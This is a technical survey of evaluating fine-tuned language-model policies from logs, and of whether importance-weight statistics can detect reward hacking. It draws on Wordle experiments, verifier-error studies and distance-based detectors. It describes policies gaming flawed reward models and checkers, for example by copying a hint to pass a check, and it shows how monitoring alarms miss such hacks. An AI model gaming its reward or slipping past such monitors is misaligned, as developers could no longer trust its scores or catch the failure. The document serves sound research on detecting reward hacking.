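Computing a weight needs no label, so the developer can save most of the labour by using the weights to choose which responses people judge. In a log of 20,000, people could judge all of the roughly 200 responses with a weight above 10, plus a random 1,000 from the whole log to estimate the shortfall on the rest, for a total of about 1,200 judgements. Bounding the two parts separately, with half of δ for each, gives an upper bound of about 0.448, which still raises a flag.

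### Responses the base policy never gives

More labels do not help with responses that never appear in the logs. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the new policy's average reward into two parts. The logs identify the part from responses the base policy sometimes gives, but not the rest. If the new policy puts a share m of its probability on responses the base policy never gives, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second part can be anything from 0 to m.

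Suppose the base policy gave A 70% of the time, B 30% of the time and C never. A and B contribute 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.26 to the new policy's average reward. The logs contain no examples of C, so the new policy's true reward could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.76, even with infinitely many logs, all judged perfectly.

No method can give a narrower range without more assumptions. Suppose C is worth 0 in one world and 1 in another. The base policy produces the same logs in both, so any method gives the same range in both. To be right in both, that range has to include 0.26 and 0.76, the new policy's true rewards in the two worlds. The base policy's true reward of 0.46 lies inside the range, so the developer can neither certify the new policy nor flag it. The reward model's score of 0.9 for C can't settle the question, because relying on it assumes away the error that the test is meant to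 detect.

Language models have the same problem in practice, even though, as Wahi notes, a model that samples without cutoffs gives every possible text some probability. Suppose the base policy gives the responses in question once in a million times, and the log has 20,000 entries. About 98% of such logs contain none of them. Suppose also that an upper bound on the fine-tuned policy's value is right 95% of the time if those responses are perfect. Then even if they are terrible, at least 93% of the time the bound will be no lower than the value the policy would have if they were perfect.

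Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the expected reward of a given action changes by at most L per unit of distance between two cases. Each covered case then limits the expected reward of the uncovered cases near it. The same assumption could narrow the range a lot for text, with distance measured between embeddings. If every unseen response lay within 0.1 of a judged one and L were 1, the range would shrink from m to 0.2m. But, as with OTROPE, a right answer and a wrong one can lie close together, so an L large enough to hold for text may hardly narrow the range. Khan and colleagues suggest varying L to see how far the conclusion depends on it. This is good practice, but the developer still has to pick the value.

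### Low training error and high regret

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) ask when training a very accurate reward model would avoid these problems. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on the training data, divided by the true reward's range. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error limit ε and regret limit L, if every policy that is optimal under a reward model with error at most ε has regret below L.

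The first result is encouraging. If the data distribution gives every response some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε. But the required ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. For a single prompt, their sufficient condition comes to

ε < p_min × L / √2

where p_min is that probability. In the toy case the base policy has a regret of 0.29, and p_min is 0.01. To guarantee a policy better than the base policy, ε would have to be below 0.002. The toy reward model's error is 0.016, eight times too large. For a 400-token response in which each token is an even choice between two words, p_min is about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, and no amount of training will bring the error below that.

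The second result holds ε fixed. A data distribution is then unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L uses only responses whose total probability in the data is below ε. A reward model can give those responses the top score and still have an average error below ε if it is exactly right everywhere else. The policy that always gives response C meets this condition whenever ε is above 0.01.

Sometimes every data distribution is unsafe. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which share a response, then the responses of at least one make up at most ε of the data, which is rare enough to exploit. With ε = 0.01, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

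Even with a penalty of any strength for leaving the base policy, a small enough ε guarantees a policy better than the base policy, provided that the data cover everything and the base policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward. For a fixed ε, the data distribution is still unsafe if the worst policy's responses have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + K), where K is a finite constant that depends on the penalty and the task. The paper also proves a version for standard fine-tuning with a KL penalty, where the reward model learns from preferences between the base policy's own responses. The guarantee fails there if every prompt has at least one bad response that the base policy gives rarely enough.

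A variant of the toy case shows why the KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Let response C have a base probability of one in a million, with A at 70% and B at 30%, and let β = 0.1. If the reward model gives C a score of about 1.89, the optimal policy produces C half the time. The resulting error in the reward model, averaged over base responses, is about two millionths. A rarer response needs a higher score, but the required score grows only logarithmically as the base probability falls, while the response's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to that probability.

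These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the check, but not that training tends to find one. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence about current methods. The results do show that a reward model's low average error on base responses is not enough to turn a certificate of its score into a certificate of true reward. That also requires a measure of coverage, as in the error-transfer inequality.

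### Heavy-tailed errors

The result in the variant above depends on the reward model being able to give a score as high as 1.89. If scores could not exceed 1, the optimal policy would give response C only 0.014% of the time. Two papers from 2024 studied how the answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

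El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assume that the measure's error is independent of the true goal. If the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's tail, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the measure's top values. The effect is very weak when the errors are normally distributed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the KL penalty and proves that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the base policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for large t, and the new policy raises that probability to 1/t.

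| t | Share of responses above t | Gain in average score | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.002 | 10,000 |

The policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy, so its true reward hardly changes if true reward is light-tailed. A test of its average reward-model score would correctly show a large gain, and its KL divergence would be small, so only the χ² divergence would reveal the change in the policy.

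They also proved that relaxing the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit.

Their experiments suggested that the scores from existing reward models are light-tailed, which is the safe case. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also ran an adversarial search for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in score, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

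But light-tailed reward models do get hacked, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that this happens because the independence assumption fails. In their example, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but it varies only when true reward is near its average. Selecting for ever higher scores then brings true reward back to that average.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes two cases in which the goal and the error can be dependent. In the first, they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The expected goal then keeps rising with the score, whatever the correlation between goal and error. If they are independent and the goal has twice the error's variance, each extra point of score raises the expected goal by two thirds of a point. In the second case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a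 power-law tail, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the score threshold divides the expected goal by 4 for one tail and by 16 for a lighter one. A developer who checks only how heavy the error's tail is can therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

Other work changed the penalty. The online post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that capping the probability ratio for every action allows a gain in true reward where the KL penalty does not. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergences, which include log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how far the average score can rise,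 for heavy tails that thin out faster than any power law. The proof does not cover the table above, which has a power-law tail. There, a limit on the divergence of order 2 would rule out the policies with large t, but a limit on one of order below 1.5 would not. Even where the theorem applies, it gives only an upper limit on the average score and no guarantee about true reward.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, after raising its scores to powers as high as 10 to create heavy tails. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for the true reward. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed, while the training scores generally kept climbing. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores were much more stable and usually rose before levelling off. The setup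 gave the Rényi penalties an advantage, because the penalty strength was the same throughout and a Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence. The test also relied on artificially heavy tails, because common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### A bound from the KL divergence alone

For bounded errors, the KL divergence does give a limit. Let e be the score minus the true reward, and suppose that e always lies in an interval of width M. Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality to show that the average gap between score and truth can change by at most

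M √(KL/2)

between the base policy and the new one. The proof takes two steps. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. Moving from one policy to the other changes the average of e by at most M times that distance, and Pinsker's inequality states that the distance is at most √(KL/2).

If a developer knows only that both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1 and M is 2.

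| KL of the whole response (nats) | Limit on the change in the gap, M = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1.72 (toy policy) | 1.85 |

The gap can never exceed 1, so for a reward model that is right on average for base responses, the bound is vacuous once the divergence reaches 0.5 nats. The small update in the earlier two-word example, from 50% to 61% on each of 400 choices, has a divergence of 10.1 nats. Knowing more about the error helps only a little. In the toy case, the error is always 0 or 0.8, so M is 0.8 and the limit is 0.74, while the actual change is 0.39.

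Even at tiny divergences, the bound cannot certify an improvement unless the error's range is narrower than the score's. By the same inequality, the gain in score is at most the score's range times √(KL/2). With a score range of 1 and M = 2, the allowance for error always exceeds the largest gain that the inequality permits. The bound can still limit the loss in true reward, which at 0.02 nats is at most 0.20 for a policy whose score has not fallen.

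Pinsker's inequality is loose, but a developer with both models can avoid it by estimating the total variation distance directly. For the toy policy, the distance is 0.5, which gives a limit of 0.40, very close to the true value. Direct estimation doesn't help with long responses. In the two-word example, the distance is about 0.97, so the gap could change by nearly M.

Wahi also shows that a larger divergence doesn't always mean a larger gap. In his example, the base policy gives three worthless responses equally often, and the reward model wrongly gives the second one a score of 1. A policy that gives the second response 40% of the time has a gap of 0.40 at a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Another policy, which mostly gives the first response, has a gap of 0.15 at 0.28 nats. The KL divergence is therefore an unreliable sign of reward hacking, whether it is small or large.

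### What further evidence buys

People who want to keep the reward-model certificate have three replies, and each adds information that the score lacks.

The cheapest check is a second reward model. If it rates response C correctly, the new policy averages 0.31 under it, against 0.455 for the base policy, and the developer can see this from free samples without any human judgements. If it also overrates C, the new policy looks good under both models. The check is therefore weaker the more the two models' errors overlap, and models trained on similar preferences may both overrate length or familiar phrasing. If there is a 5% chance that the whole family of reward models shares a flaw, adding more of them will not bring the risk of missing it below 5%. Wahi warns against confusing this kind of independence with the use of new prompts, which can expose memorised cases but not a shortcut that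 the reward model overrates on every prompt.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a second model did expose the problem, but the conditions were favourable. The second model was stronger and had learned from far more data, and only the first model's scores were distorted. Majka and El-Mhamdi would combine several measures into one. This may well improve the training signal, but the combined models then become part of what the policy optimises, so they can no longer serve as an outside check. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one score rises and the other falls, at least one model is wrong about the change, which is a good reason to pay for human judgements.

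Fresh human labels on the new policy's responses help most, because they bound true reward directly, without assumptions about coverage or the reward model. For the toy policy, 20 labels were enough with an approximate bound, while Hoeffding's inequality, which is exact, needs about 72 at δ = 0.05. The same conclusion took about 11,700 judged logs, or 1,200 well-chosen ones from a log of 20,000. Smaller harms require many more labels, and a fall of 0.01 would need about 15,000 by Hoeffding's inequality. The labels also have to measure what the developer cares about, which users' thumbs-up clicks may not do.

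The last reply is to assume a limit on the reward model's error, such as on its range, its mean square, or its correlation with the true reward, as in Theorem 5.1. This assumption needs no labels and can turn a certificate on the score into a bound on true reward. But it has to hold on responses that are rare in the logs, where the developer is least able to check it. It is easiest to defend when the task limits the error, for example when a program verifies most of the answer and the reward model judges only the style.

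For a single release, developers can resolve the dispute in practice by having people judge a modest random sample of the new policy's responses. To test whether developers can safely do without those labels, researchers could train many policies against one reward model, collect the responses whose probability rose most, and have people judge them. They could then count how often a second, separately trained reward model overrates the same responses. If that rarely happens, even after strong optimisation, a pair of score certificates would be decent evidence against hacking, but if it happens often, the second certificate adds little to the first. Coding tasks with hidden tests would be a good place to start, because their true reward is easy to measure.

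## Whether a failed certificate is a sign of hacking

A developer who cannot get human judgements might still hope to learn something from a failed certificate. If reward hacking takes a policy away from what the base policy normally does, it should also make the importance weights collapse. The estimate would then be useless, but the collapse could warn the developer of hacking.

Part of this argument is sound. To raise the average score by g standard deviations, a policy needs a χ² of at least g². If its true reward falls at the same time, rearranging Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues shows that it needs

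χ² > g² / (1 − ρ²)

For the toy reward model, whose correlation ρ with the true reward is about 0.68, a hacking policy must have at least 1.85 times the χ² of the nearest policy with the same gain in score. The factor rises to about ten at a correlation of 0.95, so a policy has to move further to hack a better reward model.

A small gain, however, requires only a small distance. Suppose a new policy gives response A 70% of the time, B 25% and C 5%. Its score rises from 0.463 to 0.475 while its true reward falls from 0.455 to 0.435. This is reward hacking, but the effective sample size (ESS) is 0.86, so an alarm based on weight collapse would not go off.

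The alarm can also go off for a good policy. If response C deserved its score of 0.9, the toy policy would raise true reward from 0.463 to 0.71, with the same weights and scores as in the hacking case. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general version of this result for models trained against an automatic checker. Their monitor sees every response, reward, probability and gradient from training. These records have the same distribution whether the responses the checker accepts are right or wrong, so the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both cases. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about reward and KL divergence, the two curves developers usually watch in training.

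An alarm based on weights can therefore work only if hacks and improvements depart from the base policy in different ways, and whether they do has to be tested experimentally.

### A test in Wordle

The most direct experiment is in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (Roussel, 2026). In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere. Roussel used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, as the player and restricted it to 156 words in order to compute the exact probability of every guess.

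Roussel first trained an ancestor model to imitate a rule-based player, then trained it further on real success at the game to get the base policy. The base policy played 2,000 logged games in which 15% of guesses were exploratory, so every word had a probability of at least about 0.15/156, or 0.001. Roussel also ran every new policy directly to check the estimates from the logs.

A flawed score that valued yellow tiles above green ones served as the reward model. It looked reasonable at first, since the base policy scored 1.72 times as high as random play and the score had a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward. The true reward was graded, with more credit for faster solutions. A policy counted as hacked if it had a higher score than the ancestor but a lower true reward on the same 200 secret words.

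Seven attempts to produce such a policy by reinforcement learning failed. When the score was averaged over turns, exploiting the flaw gained only about 0.04 over normal play, and some runs produced better Wordle players instead. Summing the score over turns, which rewards long games, raised the advantage to about 1.2. In the sixth attempt, games lengthened to six turns partway through training but were short again by the end. Removing the KL penalty in the seventh attempt did not help.

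Roussel therefore wrote a scripted teacher that chose words for their expected flawed score and avoided words that might be the answer, then trained the model to imitate it. This produced one model that hacked severely and solved only 12.5% of games, and another that hacked less severely and solved 24%.

A subtler hacker learned from a teacher that pursued the flawed score for about four and a half turns and then tried to solve the puzzle. The hacker solved 64.5% of games, compared with 53% for the ancestor and 58% for the base policy, so a developer who tracked only this measure would have released it. Its score was higher than the ancestor's (0.527 compared with 0.390), but its true reward was lower (0.207 compared with 0.245) because it took longer.

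### A hack that vanished on replication

An earlier version of the subtle hacker, whose teacher switched to solving after four turns, also passed the test at first, when its true reward fell by 0.051. Roussel then found that the policies had been playing different secret words, because one random-number generator chose both the words and the guesses. The saved model was also missing its weights, so Roussel had to retrain it. When every policy played the same words, two new runs of the same recipe changed true reward by −0.002 and +0.002. Roussel withdrew the result because the policy had passed by chance.

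The remaining subtle hacker deserves some of the same caution. Its fall of 0.038 is smaller than the one that vanished, and it did better than the ancestor on about 36% of the words and worse on 35%. An accidental second run gave identical results, but it repeated the same training and the same games, so it can't show whether the fall was due to chance. However, a teacher that switched after five turns produced a fall of 0.119, so one would expect four and a half turns to produce a fall between zero and 0.119.

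### What the weights showed

The table gives results for the three hackers, the withdrawn policy and four others. The floor share is the percentage of a policy's guesses to which the base policy gives the minimum probability, about 0.001.

| Policy | ESS | Largest weight | Estimated score | Score in direct play | Floor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift | 0.64 | 7 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 5% |
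| Sixth attempt, not hacked | 0.48 | 29 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 2% |
| Degraded | 0.12 | 42 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 12% |
| Genuine improver | 0.03 | 169 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 1% |
| Withdrawn | 0.00 | 15 | 0.504 | 0.563 | 12% |
| Subtle hacker | 0.00 | 64 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 15% |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 2,041 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 16% |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 223 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 15% |

Roussel had decided beforehand to trust an estimate only if the ESS was at least 0.05. All three hacking policies fell far below that threshold. The harmless drift, a policy trained like the base policy but with slightly different settings, was far above it, and its estimate was accurate. At this stage, a failed certificate looked promising as a sign of hacking.

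Two more policies ruled out treating a failed certificate as a sign of hacking. The improver had trained on further examples from the good rule-based player, and its true reward was 0.527, about twice the base policy's. Its ESS was only 0.03, which set off a false alarm. The degraded policy had trained on the ancestor's games with the highest total score, which made both its average score and its true reward worse. Its ESS of 0.12 set off no alarm. The estimate from the logs, 0.365, was close to the truth and correctly below the base policy's 0.396.

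The withdrawn policy is a second false alarm. Its ESS was also 0.00, but its true reward had not fallen. Only three of the five policies that set off the alarm were hacking.

A developer would have learned even less from a failed certificate than from a low ESS. The first three policies in the table did not clearly beat the base policy's score, so they should fail under any valid lower bound. The other five had weights too erratic for the clipped bound to certify anything from 2,000 games. A developer who required a certified improvement would have rejected all eight policies, including the best one.

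### Comparing policies at the same distance

The hacking policies had moved much further from the base policy than the harmless drift policy had, so any measure of distance would separate them. Roussel therefore looked for a harmless policy as far from the base policy as each hacking policy, using the variance of the logged importance weights as the distance. Roussel adjusted this variance by changing the drift policy's temperature, which controls how random its guesses are.

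The severe hacker had no match, because temperatures high enough to reach its variance cut the share of games solved to 24–28%. The mild hacker had no match either. For the subtle hacker, a temperature of 0.80 gave a variance ratio of 0.84. The matched policy was clearly harmless, with a true reward of 0.347 compared with 0.256 for the base policy.

Roussel split the logs into 20 subsets and computed six diagnostics on each. Three of them separated the two policies perfectly: the ESS, the entropy of the weights (how evenly they are spread) and the share of the total weight held by the top 1% of games. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic also had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between score and true reward than with the variance of the weights, by a margin of 0.15. None of the six did, though the ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 where it needed 0.50.

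The perfect separation is not evidence of a hidden signal, because the two policies were probably not equally far from the base policy. If a set of weights has average m and variance V, then

ESS = m² / (m² + V)

so two policies with nearly the same variance can differ much in ESS only if their average weights differ. The average should be 1 for any policy that the logs cover. It can be no larger than the ESS times the largest weight, which for the subtle hacker is less than 0.005 × 64, or 0.32. The logs therefore missed more than two thirds of its behaviour, and the variance computed from them understated how far it had moved.

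The failure to find a specific diagnostic is also weak evidence. A policy's true gap is the same in every subset, so any variation in its estimated gap across subsets is sampling noise. Roussel points out that the hacker's gap was estimated with the same collapsed weights as the diagnostics, which could create a correlation by itself. Twenty subsets are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.44 from one of 0.50.

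### Guesses the base policy almost never makes

The floor share looks more promising than the ESS as a sign of hacking. It was at most 5% for the drift, the sixth attempt and the improver, 12% for the degraded policy, and 15% to 16% for the hackers. The improver had moved far from the base policy, but mostly by choosing differently among words that were also plausible under the base policy.

The two measures differ because the ESS depends on how concentrated the unusual guesses are. A floor word has a weight of about 10 if the new policy plays it 1% of the time, and about 520 if the policy plays it half the time. The degraded policy could therefore have a high floor share and a usable ESS if it spread its unusual guesses over many words.

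Roussel calls the floor share a candidate signal, not a detector. The withdrawn policy gives another reason for doubt. Its true reward was unchanged, but its floor share was 12%, the same as the degraded policy's and only three percentage points from the hackers'.

The way Roussel built the hackers may also explain the pattern. They imitated a scripted teacher that avoided words that might be the answer, whereas the base policy had learned to prefer words that fit the clues so far. Imitating that teacher would push a policy towards words the base policy avoids, whether or not hacking normally does so. All the hackers also exploited the same flawed score, and the reweighting results come from a single random seed on a tiny model. A chatbot's logs also have no built-in floor, so a developer would have to choose a cut-off, such as a token probability below 0.001 under the base policy.

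### Hacking within familiar behaviour

Roussel did not build a hacker that uses only words that are plausible under the base policy, and was unsure whether one could exist. An experiment by Moya and colleagues suggests that one can, at least outside Wordle. They had Qwen2-0.5B replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. Copying the hint therefore passed the check without solving the task.

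Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers the checker would reject. Reinforcement learning then raised the checker's acceptance rate on test prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct (averages over five seeds).

If the starting model copied the hint about 30% of the time and the final model about 97% of the time, a copied answer has a weight of only 3.2 and the ESS is about 0.32. This is six times Roussel's threshold, so the alarm would not go off even though the policy fails almost every task. Human judgements of the old answers would easily reveal the hack, because a log of 1,000 answers would contain about 300 copies of it. Judged logs are therefore best at revealing the hacks that are hardest to detect from the weights.

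The hack in this experiment was planted in the training examples, but something similar may happen by accident. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking can already be latent after supervised fine-tuning and that reinforcement learning then amplifies it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that familiar hacks also tend to appear first. They trained Qwen3-4B against a language-model judge to which they had added a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words. Early in training, they compared how often the rewarded habit appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers. Hacking began between steps 68 and 116 when the habit was about equally common in both, but after step 460 when the odds of finding it in a successful answer were only about half those in an unsuccessful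 one. Hacking never began in two of the eight combinations of bias and task, perhaps because the habit was too rare for the model to discover.

### Other detectors based on distance

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether distance from a trusted policy could be used to detect problematic policies in traffic and pandemic simulators. The trusted policy had acceptable true reward, and they measured how differently each new policy chose its actions. They defined a detector's accuracy as the chance that it rated a random problematic policy as more unusual than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%.

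The average distance over a run reached 89% on one traffic task but only 45% on the pandemic task. The range of distances within a run reached 88% on the pandemic task but fell to 57% on another traffic task. Each of the three reported detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, and a developer would not know in advance which to trust. The individual figures are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

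Distance may work better when it ignores differences that people do not care about. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model that compresses each response into a short vector and discards information irrelevant to human preferences. Their detector has three steps:

1. Compute the average and the covariance of the vectors of the base policy's responses.
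2. Measure each new response's Mahalanobis distance from that average, which counts a deviation as larger if base responses vary little in its direction.
3. Flag the response if a base response would be that far away less than 1% of the time, assuming that the vectors follow a bell curve.

The share of flagged responses measures how severe the hacking is. Across four language models and fifteen data sets, hacked responses lay far from the base responses, while other fine-tuned responses stayed close. The ESS failed to make this distinction in Wordle.

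But GPT-4 decided which responses were hacked by looking for common patterns, so the result shows only that the detector finds recognisable hacks. The pattern that the detector looks for also does not appear in standard reward models, and *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, warns that the detector does not work with them. The detector relies on a reward model that has learned what people care about, which is what a hacked reward model has failed to learn.

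Other detectors look for anomalies in training statistics. One detector in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) flags rewards more unusual than 90% of the training data, so it would flag about one in ten ordinary cases.

EleutherAI used the trend in reweighted estimates to predict exploits in its coding experiment. This trend could also serve as an alarm, but the method needs examples of the exploit in advance.

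Reading the responses may work better than measuring their distance. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, responses and scores from six training runs with hacking, but did not tell it what bias had been planted. The better version of the agent compared early responses with late ones and dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. This does not contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, because the agent also uses its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like. All six runs contained hacking, so this result does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

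### Using the alarm and testing it further

Weight statistics can help a developer decide which candidates to test first. If ten checkpoints are waiting and people can judge only two this week, it makes sense to start with those that most often do things the base policy almost never does. In Wordle, ranking by floor share would have put the three hacking policies first, while ranking by ESS would have put them level with the withdrawn policy. A wrong ranking does little harm as long as every candidate is tested directly before release. But if a developer skips the test whenever the weight statistics look normal, a policy whose hack is built from behaviour common in the base policy would be released.

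A better experiment would vary how common the hack is in the base policy's behaviour. Researchers could plant flaws in a judge, as Wang and colleagues did, so that some flaws reward habits found in a third of base responses and others reward habits found in one in 10,000. They would train policies by ordinary reinforcement learning against both the flawed and the clean judge, with several seeds for each, and compare hacked and harmless policies with the same gain in score. They would measure distance on responses from the new policies, because estimates from logs are too low when coverage is poor.

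The floor share would be a sign of hacking if it separated hacked from harmless policies even when the hack was common in the base policy. If it worked only for behaviors that were rare in the base policy, it would detect novelty, and its value would depend on how often real hacks are novel. The harmless policies should include some that improve by doing things the base policy almost never did, because a company would least want to reject those.
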